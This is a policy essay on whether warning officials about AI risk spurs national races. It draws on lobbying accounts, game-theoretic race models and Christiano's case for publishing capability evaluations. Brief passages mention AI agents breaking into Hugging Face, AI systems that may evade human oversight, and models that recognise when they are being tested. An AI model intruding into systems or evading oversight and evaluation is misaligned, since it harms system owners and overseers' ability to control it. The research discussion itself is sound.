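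Trump also met China's leader, Xi Jinping, that month. On 25 September the United States announced a series of talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Trump's refusal to slow down is compatible with the accord and the talks. The United States could lose its lead if it slowed down and China didn't, whereas a channel for reporting accidents requires little sacrifice and is useful even to a country determined to win. A government that sees AI as a competition can therefore accept a good deal of caution as long as it doesn't affect speed. It is hard to tell how much of this Amodei caused, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave officials a reason to act independent of any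 essay.

The European Union and New York State have passed binding rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and legislators added the rules for these models after ChatGPT appeared. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for testing, including for signs that people could lose control of them.

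| Warning | Audience | Money that followed | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate forums and briefings, 2023 | US senators | Proposal for at least $32bn a year, a figure from 2021 | Few specific proposals |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | British government | £100m already announced, turned towards safety; £200m more for computers | International declaration, but no binding law |
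| Concern about Chinese competition, 2024 | US-China commission | Proposal for a Manhattan-style AGI programme | No measure for controlling AGI |
| Amodei's essay and recent AI incidents, 2026 | Trump administration | None clearly linked to the warning | Voluntary accord and a channel with China |

The boldest spending proposals came from Americans who already cared about competition with China. That suggests the audience matters more than the warning, but four cases chosen because they are well known can't establish it. The officials also heard different things. The British government was responding to a statement about extinction, while the commission's main subject was China.

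### Briefing legislators

People who brief legislators can observe their reactions more closely. Several have published accounts, but all were judging their own work or that of a close ally.

In May and June 2023 Akash Wasil, who was working on policy at the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, presents his account as a dialogue, with Wasil writing as Orpheus. He had expected people to laugh at talk of extinction but found them open-minded and keen to learn. About one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted about four staff members who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help.

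Many people seemed genuinely worried and were glad that somebody else was working on the problem, but had no plans to work on it themselves. This reaction was more common than wanting to regulate or to race. Some people were already thinking about competition in 2023, and asked how to regulate AI "without losing to China". Wasil doesn't mention anyone who responded by wanting to build AGI, but this is only weak evidence that nobody did. He mostly met junior staff, who don't set budgets, and an official who began planning a military programme would have had no reason to tell him.

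He says the results are hard to judge because staff are supposed to be polite and wouldn't have told him that he had wasted their time. One fairly prominent person in AI policy had told him not to go. He rarely emphasised that people might lose control of AI, and included it in a longer list of dangers. He would probably emphasise it more if he did it again.

Green-Lowe's group held 406 congressional meetings in under two years, and he was startled by how many staff had never heard that AI could pose a catastrophic threat to public safety. He was writing to ask for donations, without which the group would have had to close within 30 days, so he had a strong reason to present its work favourably. The number of meetings is probably reliable, but his belief that the same offices would ask him for advice after an AI disaster is harder to check.

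### A hundred and twenty-five signatures

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, has briefed British legislators on a larger scale. It asks each to support a short statement that mentions the risk of extinction, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. Others suspected that executives talked about extinction to attract investment. Even so, one in three of the parliamentarians she met agreed to support ControlAI's statement,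 although people had told the organisation at the start that no politician would sign anything so strongly worded.

García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. She says progress was slow until about 40 or 50 had signed, after which supporters began to introduce their colleagues. By May there were 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In July, Fortune (2026) reported more than 125.

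lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post written with a colleague, puts the success rate at about 48.5% of politicians who had not already supported the campaign before a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings with one politician each would yield about 78 signatures, so either some meetings included several politicians or a good many people signed in another way. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclose, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They compare the campaign with eight others and conclude that it recruited supporters unusually quickly for its size, with about three people working on Parliament.

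Signatures have so far led to debates and proposals. Supporters held two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who drafted it with ControlAI's help, has also introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills like this, introduced by individual members without the government's backing, very rarely become law. Andrea's *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* credits the group's work with a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence in Canada.

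Passing a law may take much more, as a comparison in lgonza's own post shows. The environmental group Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a British climate law in 2005, collected 412 MPs' signatures and got its law in three and a half years. But it had well over 100 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

Most of ControlAI's supporters also don't run the government. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the industry's total covers more than 50 organisations. Still, if many ministers hear mainly about AI's commercial benefits, a few briefings about its dangers probably won't be what persuades them that it is powerful.

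None of these accounts describes a legislator who heard about the risk of extinction and then demanded that Britain build superintelligence first. That is mildly encouraging, although campaigners might not notice such a legislator, and an ordinary MP would have no budget to pursue the idea. ControlAI also gives every listener something cautious to do. After a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what he was supposed to do, since he could "go home very aware" and still not know, she began raising practical steps earlier. The researcher Richard Ngo has argued that raising awareness is most likely to backfire when the speaker has no concrete proposal, because worried people may then turn to racing.

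### Believing that AI matters and believing that nobody can control it

Officials can take AI very seriously without believing that its makers might lose control of it. As in the two-state game described earlier, officials have a reason to slow down only if they think it fairly likely that their own country's AI could escape its makers' control.

Officials' requests are a fair guide to what they believe about AI. An official who mainly thinks AI is important will probably ask for chips, data centres and national champions, while one who thinks nobody can control it is more likely to ask for independent tests, a power to shut systems down, or a treaty.

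Two warnings to the British Parliament in 2026 show the contrast. ControlAI had used a statement about extinction to recruit some of the MPs who proposed emergency shutdown powers in March. In July, Oxford researchers warned MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems. The next day, a Commons committee report said the country might not be able to count "even on its allies" for technology and called for a clearer strategy on technological sovereignty, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). The briefing came too late to have caused the report, but the two episodes show how one legislature can, within a few months, see AI both as something to restrain and as something to secure access to, depending on which danger its members have in mind.

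Officials can also worry about misuse without doubting that developers control their systems. Green-Lowe describes a December 2024 bill from Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues that addressed AI's possible role in weapons of mass destruction but not the risk that AI's aims might conflict with people's. A government that fears only enemies and criminals may conclude that it should race to build better AI to defend against them.

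An advocate who has spent two years briefing European and international officials argued in mid-2026 that most senior policymakers had never heard the argument about catastrophic risk or had a serious conversation about it. The advocate's evidence is partly personal impressions, but there are also some counts. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised loss of control in some form, but under 1% discussed it in terms of extinction or humanity permanently losing power.

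The advocate runs an organisation that does this kind of briefing and admits to a conflict of interest. The counts are also ambiguous, because a legislator can understand a risk and say nothing about it in public. But the advocate's experience with Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld in April 2026, is informative. The announcement made it easier to discuss cyberattacks with ministers' advisers, but the conversation tended to stop there, and some asked whether it was all hype. In Europe, safety seemed to become a lower priority after the episode and there was a push for sovereignty, apparently because the demonstration of AI's power had persuaded officials that Europe should have powerful AI of its own.

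Some officials hear about the problem of controlling AI from people they trust. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has warned of future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library records that a member of the Lords then asked the government what it was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. The head of MI5 is well placed to give this warning in the national security culture that worries Karnofsky, because people are unlikely to suspect him of indifference to foreign rivals.

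### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cambridge researchers who study the social effects of AI, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous in itself. Even if no race exists, people who think they are in one have less patience for careful discussion of what AI should be for. Calling it a race may also start a real one, in which developers neglect safety to save time. The winner may then gain far too much power over everyone else.

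Talk of a race leads to a real one when the rival responds. American officials justify a crash programme by saying that China is racing to build AGI. Chinese officials hear about the programme and start their own. The American claim may have been false at first, but it is now true, and the officials who made it will feel vindicated.

A mistaken speech does more harm the more strongly each government reacts to the other. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a speech makes the United States 10 percentage points more likely to start a crash programme, and that each government then raises its own likelihood by half of any rise it sees in the other's. China's likelihood goes up by 5 points, America's by another 2.5, and so on, until the total rise is about 13 points for the United States and 7 for China. If each government instead matches 90% of the other's rise, the totals are about 53 and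 47 points.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), after American politicians and company leaders began talking about a race with China towards AGI or superintelligence. He argued that there was little evidence that China was in such a race, and that its policy seemed to focus more on using AI throughout the economy. The two countries were competing over chips, products and military uses, which is different from racing to build superintelligence.

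If he was right about China, the claim that it was sprinting to AGI was false, and so not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, which covers only true information. A speaker who wants to warn officials without starting a race could then omit or correct the claim without weakening her argument that AI is dangerous. But the claim is difficult to check, because a secret programme would leave little public evidence, and an intelligence official may think it safer to assume that one exists.

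Some critics of people who warn about AI predict that if the American government becomes convinced that AI is the key to humanity's future, it will develop AI for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. They say it has done the same with other powerful technologies for a hundred years. The commission's report is the best evidence for this view, and the British institute is the best evidence against it, though Britain had less chance of winning a race.

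The usual reply is that governments already wanted AI for economic and military reasons, so a warning mostly adds caution. The dates support this. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The American security commission proposed its $32bn in 2021, and Britain announced its £100m in April 2023, before the statement on extinction. According to the US-China commission, China was subsidising AI as one of several industries in which it sought global dominance.

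But governments can want AI without wanting AGI. They can fund hospital software, drones and chip factories without believing that any machine will soon match people at most intellectual work. A warning that assumes such a machine is coming may give officials an idea they did not get from industry lobbyists. By 2024, the US-China commission had moved from advocating competition over AI to advocating a race for AGI, and governments' existing interest in AI does not explain that change. Advocates have more reason to take this part of the hazard seriously than any other, and some do. In early 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plans, one person drafting a response was unsure whether to mention AGI at all, and considered proposing a committee to study it, like the one Roosevelt set up to study uranium.

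By late 2026, a speaker who told senior officials in Washington or Beijing that superintelligence might be possible would have revealed little, because the two governments had already agreed to hold talks that the American side named after superintelligence. She could still tell them that nobody knows how to control it, which many legislators seem not to have heard. The officials who know least about AGI's potential are now more likely to work for governments that could not build it themselves, though those governments could still pay for computers or join a larger country's programme.

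## When does knowledge of rivals' progress make a race more dangerous?

Knowing how far a rival has got makes a race most dangerous when the two are close and a small lead is almost sure to win. When luck matters more, the same knowledge can make the race safer. These results come from mathematical models in which teams or states race to build a dangerous technology. The models show why the same kind of news can affect different pairs of rivals in opposite ways, but they can't predict what a real government will do.

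### A race that the highest score wins

Several later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI succeeds. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

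A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, with an enmity of 1 between them and a maximum capability of 1.8 (the numbers are invented). How careful the teams are depends on what they know.

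If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each sets its safety at the maximum capability divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams. That is 1.8/2, or 0.9, so the risk of disaster is 10%. Neither team has a reason to change its safety level. If one team cut its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/1.8, or about 0.56 percentage points. A win is worth about 0.9, so the team would gain about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, a loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain.

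If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it sets its safety at that capability divided by 1 plus the enmity, which here means dividing by 2. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, while a team with 0.4 chooses only 0.2, because it can win only if its rival is also weak, and then a small gain in speed can decide the race. The stronger team still wins, and its capability averages 1.2, so its safety averages 0.6 and the risk is 40%.

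If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals the gap between them divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the enmity is 1. The second team can overtake only by being at least 0.3 less safe than the leader. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer that small chance of success to none. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the second team could win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the risk is 45%.

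| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if neither knows anything | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 10% | 75% | 60% |
| Average over all pairs | 10% | 40% | 45% |

The teams would be safest if none of them knew about any team's progress, and when enmity between them is high, they are in the most danger if they all know every team's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising and called it an example of an information hazard.

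Public knowledge adds only five points to the average risk, but it nearly triples the risk for two strong teams that are close together and removes it for two that are far apart. Someone deciding whether to speak who already knows the gap between the teams should therefore give it more weight than the average.

The ranking also depends on enmity. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk with public knowledge drops from 45% to about 25%. If the maximum capability is also only 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more than skill, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, with a risk of 67% rather than 78%.

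Complete ignorance is safest in every case, but it is hard to recommend. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A frontier developer with products on sale knows much more about its own position than those researchers did.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model a state's score only improves its chances, according to a formula called a contest function:

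Chance that A wins = exp(m × A's score) / [exp(m × A's score) + exp(m × B's score)]

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is zero, each side has a 50% chance whatever it does. As m becomes very large, the side with the higher score is certain to win and the model becomes the earlier one.

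The effect is clearest when two equally capable states know they are equal. If enmity is 1, the payoffs imply that each state sets its safety at 2/m, up to a maximum of 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% |

At a decisiveness of 2, cutting corners risks a disaster and only slightly improves a state's odds of winning, so neither state does it, but at 20 even a tiny lead is worth nearly any risk.

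News about a rival may therefore lead states to cut corners to get ahead if they learn that they are close, or to compete less if they learn that they are far apart. With a decisiveness of 6 and a gap of 1 between the two states, the leader's safety rises to about 0.94, the leader wins about 82% of the time, and the risk falls from 67% to about 19%.

Which effect is stronger on average depends on decisiveness. When decisiveness is very low, the race is safe whatever the states know. At middling levels, the race is riskiest when each state knows only its own capability (private knowledge), and at high levels it is riskiest when all states know each other's capabilities (public knowledge). Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, in which public knowledge becomes riskier than private knowledge above a decisiveness of 6. Knowing nothing is never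 riskier than knowing only one's own capability.

Private knowledge is worst at intermediate levels of decisiveness because some states become careful more slowly than others as decisiveness falls. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from closely matched states, for which luck matters most, and these states quickly find that cutting corners isn't worth it. The danger under private capabilities comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, and they are slower to become careful.

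The relaxing effect applies mostly to the leader. In the example with a gap of 1, the laggard's safety is only about 0.2. If the highest score is certain to win, the laggard's safety equals the leader's multiplied by 1 minus the enmity, so at an enmity of 0.9 the laggard's safety is 0.1 even when the leader is perfectly safe. The laggard's low safety does little harm if only the winner can cause a disaster, since such a laggard seldom wins.

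It matters more if a losing state can cause a disaster too, for example by testing a half-finished system. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this with a parameter called gamma, the winner's share of overall safety, which runs from 1 down to 0.5:

Overall safety = gamma × winner's safety + (1 – gamma) × loser's safety

If the winner chose 0.8 and the loser 0.2, the risk is 20% when gamma is 1 but 50% when it is 0.5. A lower gamma also changes how the states behave, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care and is tempted to leave the effort to the other. In the earlier example with no information, lowering gamma from 1 to 0.5 would reduce each team's safety from 0.9 to 0.45. Some weak states become more careful, since their choices count even if they lose, but the overall risk still rises.

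A related model also suggests that a large gap may not be safe. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap made the race riskier when enmity was high.

### Missiles, satellites and a laboratory game

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases. They think public knowledge of the small gap between the rivals raised the risk in the space race. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had let its own programme slip, launched a satellite four months later. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons didn't provoke a race, because its rivals did not know how far its programme had advanced. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons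 but are far behind have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of trying to catch up.

The fourth case is the race to build intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to catch up. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its real capabilities.

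The dates only partly fit this argument. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after it had learned the truth. A false belief may have started the programme, but it can't explain why the programme kept growing. The researchers also chose all four cases as illustrations that fit the model, and other factors, such as pressure from the superpowers, could explain several of them.

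Experiments could test the models more directly, but few have been run. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe development also raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

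The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The rival's last move did predict them. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 80–90% higher if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. In the most detailed analyses, being ahead made players significantly more careful in one version but not in another, and the researchers looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed.

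The experiment suggests that people respond to a rival's recklessness as well as its position. If so, news that a competitor has cut its safety testing could be more dangerous than news that it has a good model. But every player could follow the rival's progress, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if they couldn't. Each player's risk-taking also endangered only that player, whereas the models assume a disaster that both sides share.

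### Telling a government or an investor that a competitor is close

A speaker who wants to warn officials about AI will often be tempted to mention a foreign competitor, because it gets their attention. The models suggest that whether this makes the race more dangerous depends on the true gap between the competitors, how decisive the officials think the race is, and how bad they think it would be to lose.

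The gap between rivals is the easiest factor to apply. If a few months will decide the outcome, the most dangerous message for a government is that its rival is a few months behind. Hearing that the rival is years behind could reassure it, especially if it had feared the opposite. Honest speakers can still leave the gap out, since an official who asks about the danger of AI doesn't always need to know how the competitors rank.

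Decisiveness is harder to judge, and nobody has measured it for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect quick and predictable progress probably think a race is decisive. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident, and the United States spent heavily. It later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. (Calculations had shown this to be very unlikely.)

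A similar change may follow if officials believe that more computing power reliably produces better AI. A speaker who says that progress is predictable, or that the next year will settle who wins, makes the race seem more decisive whether or not it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can therefore add to the risk. Their 2023 example was excitement about large language models, which shows how hard it is to tell hype from an accurate forecast when the forecast is made.

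A warning can also raise enmity, which in the model is high if the rivals dislike each other or if the winner would gain a great deal of power over the loser. An official who learns that AGI could overwhelm every other military has a new reason to fear losing, even to a country he has no quarrel with.

For these reasons, "our rival is close, and whoever gets there first will dominate the world" is probably the worst thing to tell a government. It combines a small gap between competitors with a decisive advantage for the winner and high enmity. A speaker who must discuss the rival could add, if she believes it, that progress is uncertain and a small lead may not last.

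These conclusions apply less directly to investors. Investors don't set a company's safety level, although they can press for a faster release. They can also move their money to the competitor, which changes how capable each company is. Both models assume that capabilities are fixed before the race starts, so they can't show whether news of a close competitor would make investors invest more, move their money to the competitor or stop investing.

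Neither model describes a confidential briefing, because "public" means that each side knows both capabilities and knows that its rival knows them too. If an adviser privately tells one government about a rival's capabilities, that government knows the gap while the rival has to guess. In their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

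### Newcomers and mistakes

Both models fix the number of competitors in advance, so they leave out the investor who hears about a race and decides to join it. This is a serious gap, since several companies in today's race began that way. According to the formulas, adding a third team to the two-team example raises the risk from 45% to 57% with public knowledge, and from 10% to 40% when nobody knows anything. News that a race is close could therefore do more harm by attracting a new team than by frightening the existing ones.

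In theory, when capabilities are private and skill matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak and reckless team wins. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) uses a model to show that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

The model also leaves out mistaken beliefs. Its competitors may be uncertain, but they know the true range of capabilities, and whatever they learn about each other is correct. Real governments are sometimes wrong about their rivals. According to a 1947 Newsweek article, Einstein, whose letter had urged Roosevelt to support uranium research, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In a case like this, accurate news about a rival removes a reason to race, even in a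 highly decisive race, unless the truth is that the two sides are level.

### When rivals can agree to slow down

Teams in both models choose their level of safety once and can't make deals. Other researchers have studied races in which rivals watch and respond to each other. In those races, knowledge of a rival's progress also lets each side check the other's promise to slow down, which it couldn't otherwise trust.

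*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that neither gets ahead of safety research.

Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If racing brings disaster at an average rate below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, endless racing is no longer stable, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while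 even if its rival kept going.

Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain in the middle range. A firm that can hide its newest model for six months can work at full speed while its rival works at half speed, and gain a lead of three months' full-speed work before the rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps to an outside evaluator. So knowledge of a rival's progress can help prevent a race if the firms have agreed to slow down, even though the same knowledge can start a race if they have no agreement.

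More openness doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational enough to stop at all. If news of a rival's stopping travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would wait too long for its rival to notice. Somewhat faster news can make matters worse when the firms trust each other moderately, since each then prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping straight away becomes stable again only when news is fast enough.

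The size of the gap between rivals also affects whether agreements work. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact works only if the gap falls within a certain range. Rivals would need to know roughly how far apart they are to tell whether the pact was worth proposing.

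### Learning about the danger as well as the lead

Neither race model includes learning about the danger. Every team already knows how its safety level affects the chance of disaster and how bad a disaster would be. For somebody warning about AI, this is the most important omission, because a real warning usually changes beliefs about both while also revealing how powerful AI is or how close a rival has come.

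Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to including this when they vary the cost of a disaster, and they find that expected safety rises or stays the same as the average cost goes up, whatever the states know about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that a greater risk of disaster favours slowing down. If these findings are right, a speaker could offset some of the harm from revealing a close rival by convincing both sides that a disaster would be worse than they had thought.

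*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the disaster threatens everyone, but only the winner gets much of the prize. The size of the danger then doesn't affect whether a state delays, so a greater danger widens the range of conditions in which states go ahead with a technology they expect to do more harm than good.

The disagreement seems to be about whether a state that holds back can expect its rival to do the same, as in the earlier game between two states. Telling officials that AI is dangerous may therefore have little effect on a race unless they believe the other side can hear the warning and might act on it.

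## Does sharing knowledge of AI's abilities reduce risk more than it speeds development?

Sharing knowledge of AI's abilities probably reduces risk more than it speeds development, though nobody has measured either effect. The fullest attempt to compare them dates from 2023, and its author called his main figure a wild guess. Some of his expectations about AI have since held up badly, but the case for telling outsiders what AI can do depends on them less than one might think.

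Paul Christiano made the argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), when he ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team there that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and has since become an independent nonprofit, METR. The team mostly tested agents, language models that use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and had to decide how much to publish about its test tasks, the results, and what the agents did well or badly.

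Christiano wanted the team to publish much more than it did. He had helped set it up, so he wasn't neutral, and he admitted it might look suspicious that all his arguments supported the same conclusion. He explained that he had backed the team because he already believed those arguments.

### Who learns from a published test

People who build language models use them constantly and have a good sense of what they can do. Officials, legislators and scientists in other fields mostly lack this experience, so they learn more from a clear test result. Christiano concluded that publishing results would do more to help society respond to AI than to help developers improve it.

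Christiano expected much of the danger in the next few years to come from surprise. A government that underestimates AI may not regulate it, and a company that underestimates its own model may guard it poorly against theft. Even a careful company may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

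He accepted that, after publication, investors who had underestimated AI might put in more money and researchers might learn from the tests how to build better systems. But in 2023 many people were already scaling up AI as fast as they could and were running short of computers and trained scientists, so each new enthusiast would add less than the one before. He also doubted that publishing a technique made it arrive much sooner, because several people tend to discover the same technique independently. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, was discovered independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

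### A day now for half a day later

Christiano also thought that faster progress now would be partly offset by slower progress later. If companies spend billions on training larger models but only millions on turning those models into agents, easy improvements to agents will go unmade, and somebody can make them all quickly once funding increases. Investing in agents early reduces this backlog, which is called an overhang.

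He guessed that work on agents that brings AI forward by one day now gives back half a day later. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much to safety researchers, because they will be able to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. Society would lose one day and get back half a day worth double, for a net effect of zero. The general rule is:

Net effect = (days returned × value of a later day) – 1

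The table gives the result in present days. Christiano was sympathetic to any return from 0 to 0.9.

| Days returned | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| –0.5 | –1.5 | –2 | –3 |
| 0 | –1 | –1 | –1 |
| 0.5 | –0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | –0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Across his range, the net result runs from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. The result depends just as much on the value of a later day. He thought one extra day for AI policy in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. If a later day is worth four times as much as a day now, acceleration is a net benefit when more than a quarter of the lost time is recovered later.

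In Christiano's central case, AI still arrives half a day sooner. The effects cancel out only if people are still alive to use the later time and use it well. One commenter on his post pointed out that this assumes the next big jump in AI's abilities won't itself cause the catastrophe. Another doubted that early work on agents would slow AI development, since the practice would help people build better agents as soon as stronger models arrived.

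Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against the claim that acceleration builds momentum. He suggested that the world would have been safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 for $250m in 2012, because spending much more on the next model would have been prohibitively difficult.

Events since 2023 fit the momentum view better. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725bn of capital spending for 2026, up from $410bn in 2025, according to the Financial Times. METR tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled roughly every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months in the longer series from 2019. Progress might have been faster still without the earlier investment, so this doesn't refute Christiano's argument.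 But popular products brought in revenue and investment that paid for larger models, and his calculation leaves out that feedback.

The first row of the table comes from one of his footnotes. He reasoned that speeding up everything by one day must bring AI forward by exactly one day, so the return averages zero across all kinds of progress. He put the return above zero for software and well below zero for computing hardware, meaning that a day of hardware acceleration now causes more acceleration later. Much of the $725bn pays for chips and data centres, so by his reasoning, money that a warning attracts in 2026 may do more harm than the work on agents he had in mind.

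### A guess of five to ten times

Christiano made "a wild guess" that, overall, the benefits of sharing information about AI's abilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from the resulting acceleration. For example, if sharing cut the risk by 20%, the acceleration would raise it by 2–4%.

His guess already reduces the estimated harm to account for the overhang. He didn't say by how much, but suppose he halved it. A reader who rejects the overhang altogether would double the estimate again, and the ratio of benefit to harm would fall to between 2.5 and 5, which still favours publishing. At the bottom of his original range, the conclusion would reverse only if the benefit were less than a fifth of what he thought, or the harm more than five times as high.

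The size of the benefit is therefore the most important thing to estimate correctly, but there is little evidence about it. Knowing that a model is dangerous reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI paused training, but neither company needed published information to learn about its own systems. Governments, which depend more on published information, mostly responded to the year's warnings with voluntary agreements and talks. Cutting the risk by tens of percent would take stronger action.

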